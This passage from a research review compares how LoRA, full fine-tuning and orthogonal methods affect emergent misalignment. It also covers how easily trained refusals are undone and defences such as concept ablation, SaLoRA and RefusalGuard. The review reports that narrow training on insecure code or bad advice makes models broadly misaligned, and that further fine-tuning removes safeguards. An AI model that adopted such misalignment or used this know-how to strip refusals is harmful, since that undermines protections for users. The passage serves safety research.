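Different learning rates do not explain the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. When Drake and Eberstadt used the same software and learning rate for both, 3.5% of the LoRA model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% of the fully fine-tuned model's.

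A change in answer format explains some of the difference. The fully fine-tuned model often answered ordinary questions with code, which could not count as misaligned. In one run, 702 of its 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose, of which one was misaligned. At the lowest learning rate tried, 6 of its 196 coherent prose answers were misaligned, about 3%, compared with 6.6% for a LoRA of rank 32. Full fine-tuning still spread misalignment less, but the difference is smaller than in the headline figures.

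### Rank, learning rate and fit

Drake and Eberstadt also varied LoRA's rank, using one seed. Broad misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, as expected if a tight limit causes spread. But a higher rank also lets the model fit the training data more closely, so they repeated ranks 1 and 64 at two other learning rates. The table lists the six runs from worst fit to best, measured by final training loss, the model's error on the training answers.

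| Rank | Learning rate | Training loss | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8 | 19.6 |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

At the lowest learning rate, the order reversed. The rank-1 model learned nothing from the insecure code and stayed aligned, while 5.1% of the rank-64 model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that misalignment would spread more in the rank-1 model at every learning rate. They now attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together.

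In these six runs, misalignment in prose rises and then falls as the fit improves. Weak training may change nothing, moderate training may strengthen a broad trait, and stronger training may build a narrow skill that makes the trait unnecessary. The rank-32 run fits this pattern less well, because its loss was at most 0.144 but its misalignment in prose was 6.6%.

Loss cannot explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning either. At a low learning rate, full fine-tuning reached a loss of 0.159, about the same as LoRA trained with the same software, but only 0.75% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 3.5% for LoRA.

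In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) had earlier proposed that LoRA has limited room for new task-specific features and so amplifies traits the model already has. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model, at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. The fit improved steadily with rank, while average misalignment started low, peaked near rank 50 and fell again.

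Drake and Eberstadt's peak was at rank 1. Their results show that a change in learning rate can reverse the order of two ranks, so the two series may cover different parts of the same rise and fall. The two experiments also used different models. Cundy's result is weak evidence because the misalignment rate was only about 2%, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. Memory limits also prevented Cundy from testing full fine-tuning.

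Schreiber and Goldstein's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that better learning removes the broad trait. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, using rank-32 LoRA for the open models, and tested saved copies of the open models throughout training. Where broad misalignment appeared, the model had already learned 93% of the task on average, so more training brought more spread. Their runs may have ended before any decline began. They also counted misalignment only once it differed significantly from that of a copy trained on secure code, so they could have missed a weak early effect.

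Comparing rates across such studies is risky. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the results depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the scoring thresholds, and that lost ability can be mistaken for misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, GPT-4o's rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that even the length of the training answers can affect the results. The gap Drake and Eberstadt found between LoRA and full fine-tuning is more reliable, because they used the same questions and judge for both.

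### Looking for the broad trait in the weights

To test whether LoRA had strengthened an existing trait, Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction for the trait in a LoRA-trained model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. They then added this direction to the activations of the base model, which had no fine-tuning. The base model gave misaligned answers 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% when they added a random direction of the same length. The base model could therefore already express some of the trait.

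They also measured how much of each weight update pushed a layer's output along this direction. With p as the direction, scaled to length 1, and n as the number of outputs, the measure is

E = n ‖ΔW p‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

The score measures how much of the weight update lies along the misaligned direction, scaled so that a random direction gives about 1. Averaged over four seeds, the instruction-following model scored 3.7 after LoRA training on insecure code and 1.7 after LoRA training on secure code. Full fine-tuning scored about 1.4 on either. LoRA put more of its change along the misaligned direction than the other methods did, but the share was still tiny. With 5,120 outputs, a score of 3.7 is about 0.07% of the update's squared size.

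That result also depends on how they found the direction, which came from LoRA-trained models. They built a second direction using only the original model's answers under "evil" and ethical instructions. Adding it also caused broad misalignment, but LoRA's updates did not concentrate on it, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. The evidence that a broad trait already exists in the original model is therefore stronger than the evidence that LoRA writes that trait into the weights.

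Another possible explanation is the size of the update. Full fine-tuning might stay narrow because it can move the weights far enough to build a separate skill. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty

λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

to full fine-tuning, where θ and θ₀ are the new and original weights. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 left broad misalignment between 0.1% and 1.1%, so keeping the weights close to their starting point did not make the misbehaviour spread.

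However, the penalty also stopped the model from learning the task. Its rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% without a penalty to 1.1% with the weakest penalty and to zero with the stronger ones, so the test cannot show what would happen if a small update did teach the model to write insecure code. The test also used only one seed.

### The shortcut explanation

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the broad trait is a shortcut. A model inclined to do harm is somewhat more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening that inclination reduces the training loss. With a low-rank LoRA, strengthening the inclination may be easier than building a separate skill. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the skill, which makes the shortcut unnecessary.

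They tested this by moving the model's activations slightly along the misaligned direction and measuring the change in loss. Before training, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so a small step in that direction made the insecure answers more likely. After full fine-tuning, the slope was close to zero, as the explanation implies. But the slope before training was also −0.37 on secure code, and training on secure code caused almost no misalignment. Most of the apparent shortcut is therefore not specific to insecure code.

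In copies of the model saved during the full fine-tuning run, broad misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, while the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67. The model evidently learned the task without first becoming broadly misaligned.

If the shortcut explanation is right, removing the link between insecure code and bad intent should also reduce the spread. Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation prompting, a published technique, to present the insecure code in training as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. With LoRA, broad misalignment fell from about 5% to zero in all three seeds. But the share of insecure code also fell from about 27% to 10%, so part of the improvement could be because the model learned the task less well.

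### Bad medical advice spreads under both methods

The advantage of full fine-tuning largely disappeared when Drake and Eberstadt trained on bad medical advice, where the harm is visible in the text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the instruction-following model, with one seed per result.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75 | 0.12 |
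| Bad medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |
| Good medical advice | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Full fine-tuning also caused misalignment rates of 13.9% with risky financial advice and 6.4% with reckless extreme-sports advice, averaged over the base and instruction-following models. How openly harmful the data were does not explain these differences, because the sports advice was rated highest for explicit harm, but misalignment spread less from it than from the medical advice.

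Drake and Eberstadt propose that spread depends on the method's capacity and on the task's distance from the model's broadly misaligned behaviour. In their account, a method with enough capacity can learn a distant task separately, but learning a close task changes the misaligned behaviour under any method. Their direct measure of this distance barely distinguished medical advice from code, so the explanation rests mainly on other results, such as the loss slopes.

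Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer better evidence that some kind of distance from the training data affects how far misalignment spreads. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. Closer questions drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Format mattered too, since bad medical advice caused less misalignment when it was rewritten as code with the same content. Misalignment from medical advice may therefore spread further in these tests partly because the test questions resemble requests for advice.

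To separate the effects of task and subject, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful answers in combinations of four tasks, such as advice and summarising, and three subjects. Misalignment generally spread more to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. These findings help explain why code and medical advice differ, but cannot explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning differ on identical code.

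That difference may also be specific to one model family. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, LoRA training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers, with no peak at low ranks. Gemma-2-27B learned to write insecure code but showed only a borderline rise in misalignment (1.7%, against 0.5% for its control). Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only two of their 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Drake and Eberstadt made only one comparison outside the general Qwen2.5 models, on the programming version of Qwen2.5-32B. In that model, 16 of 400 answers were misaligned after LoRA and 1 of 160 after full fine-tuning.

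A higher rank can increase the spread. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images, to give racist answers about photographs of faces. On unrelated questions about other images, its misalignment score rose from 39 out of 100 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. The distance explanation would lead us to expect some spread, because racist answers are openly harmful, but it does not explain why the spread increases with rank. The higher-rank models may have learned the harmful behaviour more thoroughly.

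### Why the broad solution may be easier

Soligo and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), which Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues summarise in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). A model can become generally misaligned with a smaller weight change than it needs to misbehave only on the training topic, and the general misalignment is also more stable. A KL penalty can suppress the spread of misalignment beyond that topic, but the spread returns after a little training without the penalty.

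On this view, even a method with plenty of capacity will tend towards the broad solution. Soligo and colleagues also found emergent misalignment when they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B on openly harmful text. Their explanation fits the medical results well, but it does not account for why full fine-tuning on insecure code had only a narrow effect in Qwen2.5-32B.

It also suggests that penalising the size of a weight change should favour broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's distance penalty did not have this effect, but their penalised models had mostly stopped learning the task. Repeating the test with a weaker penalty, or with medical advice, would be more informative. Medical advice could give a different result because the broad solution might be the smaller weight change for that task but not for insecure code.

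### Removing a direction during training

If training uses a broad trait as a shortcut, researchers could block the shortcut directly. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, do this by removing unwanted directions from the model's activations throughout training. For a single direction p of length 1, this replaces an activation h with

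h − (p · h)p.

The training signal then cannot strengthen the trait along p in that layer. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

The researchers found the directions by comparing activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, then reading the texts that activated each direction most strongly. Some directions responded to text about violence or illegal activity. In the insecure-code experiments, the best version of the method reduced misalignment about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they report a tenfold reduction in the introduction and an 18-fold reduction in the results section. The models could still write insecure code, and they were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples whose code was equally insecure.

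Drake and Eberstadt applied the same idea to their single misaligned direction when training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. Removing that direction reduced misalignment from about 5% to between 0.8% and 1.6% across three seeds, while removing a random direction left it between 4.4% and 6.0%. The trait therefore contributes to the spread, though some misalignment remained. kh4dien and colleagues warn that a model may find ways around the removed directions, or generalise badly in some other way.

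Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from the misaligned direction during training made the spread worse. They subtracted a fixed amount of that direction from the activations while fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, then stopped subtracting it for the tests. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over three seeds. Subtracting a random direction did not raise misalignment.

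This can happen because the weights compensate for the subtraction. Suppose the training answers fit best when the activation along the direction is 2, and the model starts at 0. If training subtracts 3, the weights must learn to produce 5, and the model is left at 5 once the subtraction stops. If training adds 2 instead, the weights don't need to change. Preventive steering uses this idea by adding an unwanted trait during training so that the model doesn't need to learn it. Kaczér and colleagues found that this prevented emergent misalignment in SFT but also interfered with learning the narrow behaviour.

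Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction works when the trait is a shortcut, but can backfire when the trait is part of a solution spread over many directions. Their experiments do not establish this, because the removal and training methods changed along with the data. For insecure code they removed the direction completely and used LoRA, while for medical advice they subtracted a fixed amount and used full fine-tuning. The calculation above shows that subtracting a fixed amount could backfire even if complete removal would not.

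The choice of direction also matters. Li and colleagues took a misaligned direction from a copy of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. The result shows that one misaligned direction cannot represent every kind of misalignment, but it does not test concept ablation, because they removed the directions after training.

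Steering one disposition can also change another. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned models on data that encouraged them to make things up, while adding a direction for that trait. With the strongest steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 4.4% of harmful requests on one benchmark, down from 72.3% without steering, though it still often made things up. Its MMLU scores hardly changed, so a test of knowledge would have missed the effect on refusal. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, increasing refusal on some safety tests and reducing it on others. Overall, the side effects on refusal were mostly helpful in these experiments.

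### What these explanations imply for OFT

The capacity explanation is ambiguous for OFT, because capacity could mean the number of trainable parameters or the number of directions in which the weights can change. In LoRA, both increase with rank. OFT separates them because it saves parameters through sparsity rather than low rank, as Qiu and colleagues point out. On Qwen2.5-32B, OFT with blocks of 32 in every layer that Drake and Eberstadt adapted would train about 58 million parameters, roughly as many as a rank-7 LoRA, but its updates would usually act in all available directions, as full fine-tuning updates can.

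If the spread of misalignment from insecure-code training depends on the number of trainable parameters, OFT should spread it about as widely as a low-rank LoRA, which gave 7.4% misaligned answers in Drake and Eberstadt's rank-8 run. If it depends on the rank of the update, OFT should be closer to full fine-tuning, which gave 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt favour an explanation based on the update's rank structure, which would mean less spread with OFT. But their rank series changed rank and parameter count together, and their distance penalty did not test the effect of either.

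The rotation itself might make a trained disposition more likely to spread. A rotated layer can only reuse its existing outputs, so bringing out an existing trait may be easier than building a separate skill. But writing insecure code may also require only a new use of existing outputs, since models see plenty of insecure code in pretraining.

A rotation limits how strongly one layer can express a trait. If p is the misaligned direction in the layer's output, the largest output along p for an input of length 1 is ‖Wp‖. OFT keeps this maximum fixed, while LoRA and full fine-tuning can increase it. But OFT can turn Wp towards the inputs that the layer usually receives, which would make the trait appear more often.

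If Soligo and colleagues are right that the broad solution needs a smaller change, a low learning rate or constrained OFT's limit on rotation could favour it. A larger rotation might allow a narrower solution, but could also cause more forgetting. Both explanations suggest that misbehaviour would also spread under OFT when the training data is openly harmful, such as bad medical advice, since it spread even under full fine-tuning.

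Nobody appears to have published a test of OFT on emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment would be a good starting point, with OFT and LoRA matched for the number of trainable parameters and for training loss. Adding HRA, the orthogonal method built from a few reflections, would help separate the effect of rank from that of rotation. If low rank causes the spread, HRA with eight reflections should spread misalignment much as a rank-8 LoRA does, while ordinary OFT should not. If misalignment did not spread beyond insecure code under either orthogonal method, that would be evidence that the rotation itself helps.

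## Reversal tests: how easily trained behaviour is undone

A limit on weight change could leave newly trained refusals easy to undo while still protecting refusals the model already had, so the two cases need separate evidence.

### New alignment followed by ordinary training

No study appears to have aligned copies of one model with OFT, LoRA, full fine-tuning and a KL penalty and then compared how much further training each copy takes to stop refusing. Yang and colleagues trained preferences by rotation with RoPO, but did not train the models further to see whether the preferences lasted. The nearest evidence concerns limits on outputs. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that refusals trained with FRPO lasted longer when the KL penalty was weaker.

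*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines inverse alignment as further training that returns a model to within a chosen distance of its behaviour before alignment, using far less data than the alignment did. Such a study could use this definition and find the smallest dataset that achieves the return for each method, which would measure how hard that method's training is to reverse.

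The copies would have to start with the same probability of answering a harmful request, and equal refusal rates do not guarantee that. Suppose one copy has a 1% chance of answering and another has a 0.01% chance. Both refuse every time in a test that takes only the most likely response. The log-odds of answering must rise by 4.6 for the first copy to reach a 50% chance, and by 9.2 for the second. The second copy would probably take longer to reverse, whichever method had trained it.

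### Does keeping abilities make reversal easier?

Gentle methods such as OFT are attractive because they preserve a model's knowledge and skills, but this may also make their alignment training easier to undo. If OFT teaches a model to refuse and leaves everything else intact, the model still knows the answers to dangerous questions and can still write them out. Further training only has to undo the refusal, which may take few examples. A harsher method might also damage this knowledge and skill, and further training would then have to rebuild them to restore the old behaviour.

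The weakest step is the assumption that harsher methods damage the abilities that matter. Full fine-tuning often causes more forgetting than LoRA, but much of the measured loss is in answer format and willingness to answer. A model that has stopped following formatting instructions may still be able to explain how a poison works. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" around them, and a little further training can revive capabilities that the wrapper hides.

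Further training can also undo alignment that was trained without a limit on weight change. O'Brien and colleagues report that it can consistently remove existing safeguards from open models within several hundred steps. If the loss of abilities in full fine-tuning made the trained behaviour much harder to undo, reversal should usually take more steps than that.

OFT is no easier to invert in practice than LoRA or full fine-tuning. Anyone who has the stored update can recover the original matrix W₀ exactly under all three methods, by computing RᵀW for OFT, since a rotation's inverse is its transpose, or by subtracting the update for the other two. Anyone who has the original weights doesn't need to. Someone with neither can't work out the rotation from the final matrix W, because every rotation of W is a possible starting matrix.

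### Behaviour can return while the weight change stays

Ordinary training may not reverse a weight change at all. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit largely stopped the models from refusing, and another shortened their answers. They then trained the edited models further in the ordinary way, allowing any weight to change. The table gives averages across the five models.

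| Measure | Original | Edited | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

SFT removed an average of 69% of the first edit's effect on refusal. To see whether it had also removed the edit, Glass and colleagues measured

reversed share = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where E is the edit, U is the weight change from later training, and ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. The share is 1 if training cancels the edit exactly and 0 if the two changes are at right angles. Across all 20 runs it never exceeded 0.79%. The models had regained their refusals by some other route, which the experiment did not identify.

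A later LoRA of rank 8 could not cancel a typical OFT update, which acts in thousands of directions, but it might still restore the old behaviour. The rotation's exact inverse is therefore even less relevant.

The experiment also shows that a behaviour may not return after further training even if the model still has the ability. After reinforcement learning, the edited models still hardly refused, although the SFT runs suggest that the ability to refuse had survived the edit. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the SFT and reinforcement learning results to how strongly the training opposed the edit. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals, while reinforcement learning gave only a sparse signal through low scores for harmful answers. They warn against treating this as a comparison of the two methods, because the data and settings differed.

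Training data that opposes the earlier behaviour cannot fully explain the reversals. The SFT data contained little that encouraged long answers, yet one model's answers returned to their original length and another's returned most of the way. Three other models kept their answers short or shortened them further.

These results concern a direct edit, whereas alignment normally comes from training, and the behaviour that returned was refusal. It is untested whether refusals trained by OFT would disappear by a similar indirect route. If they did, the geometry of the original update would be a poor guide to how long they last.

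### Elasticity: the pull of pretraining

Ji and colleagues explain fragile alignment by the amount of data behind it. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a small dataset for further training. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. Under assumptions about how probability is spread over the texts, they prove that both measures rise as D₃ grows, at rates related by

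dγ₂/dl = Θ(k dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|.

The symbol Θ means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring far more than the stiff one. In their experiments, performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the models had returned to their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

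The proof describes a model that compresses all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually leaves out the earlier data. The formula also has no term for how the weights can change, so it gives the same prediction for OFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning. It implies that the remedy is more alignment data, whatever the training method.

Ji and colleagues report that more deeply aligned models return faster to their pretrained behaviour. This seems to conflict with the FRPO results, in which Sabbaghi and colleagues found that refusals lasted longer when the model could move further from its starting point. Both can be true, because a model that moves back faster may also have further to go. Suppose the distance from the old behaviour shrinks by a tenth at each step, and refusals fail once it drops below 1. If the distance starts at 4, it shrinks by 0.4 in the first step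 and refusals fail after 14 steps. If it starts at 8, it shrinks by 0.8 in the first step, but refusals fail only after 20 steps.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Reversal is much harder when a model really lacks an ability. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

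The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains LoRA adapters to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training.

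This supports one part of the argument from preserved ability, that a model takes longer to learn a subject than to recover a disposition. But a method that causes more forgetting won't necessarily produce alignment that is harder to undo. The filter removed one dangerous subject and left other abilities intact. By contrast, full fine-tuning on refusals can lower scores on harmless tests while leaving the dangerous knowledge available to later training.

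Filtering also does not teach a model to refuse. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood attacks that combined such information with further training. A developer who wants lasting protection against misuse of particular knowledge may therefore need both to keep that knowledge out of the model and to train the model to refuse. OFT aims to preserve what a model knows, so it could help only with training the model to refuse.

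### Existing refusals under later fine-tuning

More research covers the second case, in which an aligned model is trained further. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), the damage occurred under full fine-tuning, and some methods that train few parameters may have been even more disruptive.

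Taraghi and colleagues compared four methods of the second kind on four chat models with seven or eight billion weights. LoRA and IA³ act inside the network. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train extra vectors that the model receives along with the user's text, and leave its weights frozen. The researchers trained the models on harmless conversations and scored safety as the percentage of safe responses to 330 harmful prompts. They discarded models that failed to run or had become far worse at conversation, which left 235.

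Safety fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but the effect varied by method. LoRA and IA³ generally preserved or slightly improved safety, while the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce it. Among the starting models, only Gemma had a significant average decline. Mistral often became safer with LoRA or IA³ but lost the most with P-Tuning. It had started at 55%, so it had far more room to improve than Llama, which started at 94%.

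The comparison includes neither OFT nor full fine-tuning, but its prompt-based results bear directly on OFT's premise. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the model's weights unchanged, so they fully preserve the angles between neurons, as OFT requires. They still reduced safety more often than LoRA did, which shows that preserving the geometry of a model's weights is not enough to preserve its refusals.

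LoRA and IA³ may also have changed the models less. Taraghi and colleagues used the same learning rates for all four methods and did not match the models by how much they had learned. IA³ trains very few parameters, which could explain why its safety scores varied least.

### Why harmless updates may drift towards refusals

As Springer and colleagues proved, training that starts at right angles to the weight directions most sensitive for refusal can still bend towards them, if the new task's loss has the right curvature. For a short training time t, the change in the weights is approximately

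θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g,

where g is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and H is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. If g is at right angles to the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. The second term can still point into them.

Suppose a model has one harmless direction x and one sensitive direction y, both starting at 0, and the new task's loss is −x + 0.2xy. At the start, only a change in x reduces the loss, so training moves along x. Once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the loss, so training starts to lower y too. After time t, x is about t and y is about −0.1t². The model has moved about 0.1 along the sensitive direction by time 1 and about 0.4 by time 2, although the first step did not change y.

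OFT can add a bend of its own. If training increases Q steadily, so that it equals tQ at time t, the Cayley formula gives

W(t) = W₀ + 2tQW₀ + 2t²Q²W₀ + …

The first-order term, 2tQW₀, may have no component in the sensitive directions even when the second-order term does. In two dimensions, a 5-degree turn moves the tip of a neuron sideways by 8.7% of its length and pulls it back by only 0.4%. At 30 degrees, the figures are 50% and 13%. LoRA also has a second-order term, because it multiplies two matrices that both change. In OFT, keeping the rotation small limits the second-order effect, but keeping the angles between neurons fixed does not.

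Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small chat models and scored their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows some of their results.

| Further training | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summarising conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
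| General instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

On the three harmless datasets, LoRA damaged Llama less than full fine-tuning did, but the two methods damaged Qwen about equally. On openly harmful examples, LoRA did more damage to both models. Llama's harmfulness score fell by 0.01 after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, although the paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

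The experiments do not confirm the proposed mechanism. Springer and colleagues measured how far the finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions, rather than the bending term, which takes too much computation for large models. After full fine-tuning, the overlap was mostly larger for the more damaging datasets. After LoRA, the pattern was unclear, possibly because of intruder dimensions. A large overlap at the end shows that training reached the sensitive directions, but not whether it bent towards them along the way or was heading there from the first step.

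### Constraints built around refusals

Some methods use examples of refusals to decide what later training must leave alone. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, restrict a LoRA update to

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)(BA − B₀A₀).

B and A are the trained matrices, and B₀ and A₀ are their starting values. The columns of U are the 32 strongest directions in a layer's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. As in OPLoRA, the left-hand bracket stops the update from changing the layer's output along these directions. SaLoRA has no right-hand bracket, so the rest of the layer's output on a harmful prompt can still change.

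WSR-Tune, the method of Kim and colleagues, freezes the coefficients that matter most for refusal after rewriting the weights in new coordinates. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit its hidden states. A penalty,

λ ‖P(h′ − h)‖²,

discourages the edits from changing directions linked to refusal. Here h and h′ are the hidden state before and after the edit, P keeps only its component along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

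The table compares SaLoRA and RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA, and WSR-Tune with ordinary full fine-tuning. The task score is average accuracy on commonsense questions for SaLoRA and accuracy in mathematics for the other two. The safety tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method and model | Further training | Unsafe, ordinary (%) | Unsafe, protected (%) | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
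|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA, Llama-2-7B | General instructions | 31.7 | 4.4 | not given | not given |
| SaLoRA, Llama-2-7B | Commonsense questions | 5.8 | 1.4 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| WSR-Tune, Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | 20.8 | 6.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| WSR-Tune, Llama-2-13B | School mathematics | 10.0 | 1.4 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| WSR-Tune, Gemma-2-9B | School mathematics | 5.4 | 5.0 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
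| RefusalGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | Ten harmful examples | 70.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| RefusalGuard, Gemma-2-9B | Ten harmful examples | 69.0 | 1.3 | 70.5 | 60.4 |

All three methods kept more refusals than ordinary training did, sometimes by a wide margin. The explanations for their success are less secure.

SaLoRA appears to improve safety, but its lead over LoRA in average accuracy on commonsense questions comes entirely from one of the eight tests, HellaSwag, where it scored 47.6% and LoRA scored 31.1%. On the other seven, SaLoRA's average is 0.3 points lower. SaLoRA starts its trainable matrices from values suited to the task. When Li and colleagues used LoRA's usual starting values instead, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA.

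Mistral-7B gave harmful answers 47.8% of the time before training on general instructions, 71.7% after training with LoRA and 36.5% after training with SaLoRA. Because SaLoRA brought the rate below its starting point, it must have done more than preserve this model's existing behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have strengthened the safety features relative to others.

Most of WSR-Tune's benefit in the main experiment came from freezing weights. On Llama-2-7B, freezing important weights in the original coordinates cut the rate of successful attacks from 20.8% to 9.2%, and switching to the new coordinates lowered it further to 6.9%. The switch also lowered accuracy in mathematics from 40.4% to 39.0%. The new coordinates had mattered much more in Kim and colleagues' preliminary experiment. Freezing only 1% of the coefficients protected the model about as well as freezing 10%.

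Freezing the wrong weights may offer no protection. Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, which freezes neurons identified as important for safety. After mathematics training on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 54.4% of the time with SN-Tune, compared with 9.3% after unrestricted training. Learning rates varied by method, so freezing may not have caused the higher attack success rate, but it did not prevent it.

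RefusalGuard's penalty seems to be essential. In a related experiment on Llama, Asif and Amiri trained the same kind of hidden-state edits without the penalty, and attacks became more successful, as they did under LoRA. However, RefusalGuard's accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than LoRA's across tests of mathematics, general instructions and science. The ten harmful training examples taught none of these subjects, so RefusalGuard probably damaged existing abilities more than LoRA did. It preserved the disposition but lost some ability, whereas an alignment method based on OFT would be meant to change the disposition without losing ability.

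SaLoRA and WSR-Tune choose what to protect once, before training. Their results suggest that a fixed choice can work fairly well, at least in short runs, despite the drift that Springer and colleagues predict. But SaLoRA protects directions in a layer's outputs, while Springer and colleagues' theorem concerns sensitive directions in the weights, so SaLoRA's success does not refute it. Like the constraint on an answer's first tokens, these methods work only if whoever does the later training uses them.

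### Checking capability as well as safety

A safety score can mislead when fine-tuning has changed how a model answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. After each of five passes through the data, they measured the coherence of the models' writing, the safety of their answers to 1,840 harmful questions and, where the new task had checkable answers, accuracy on that task.

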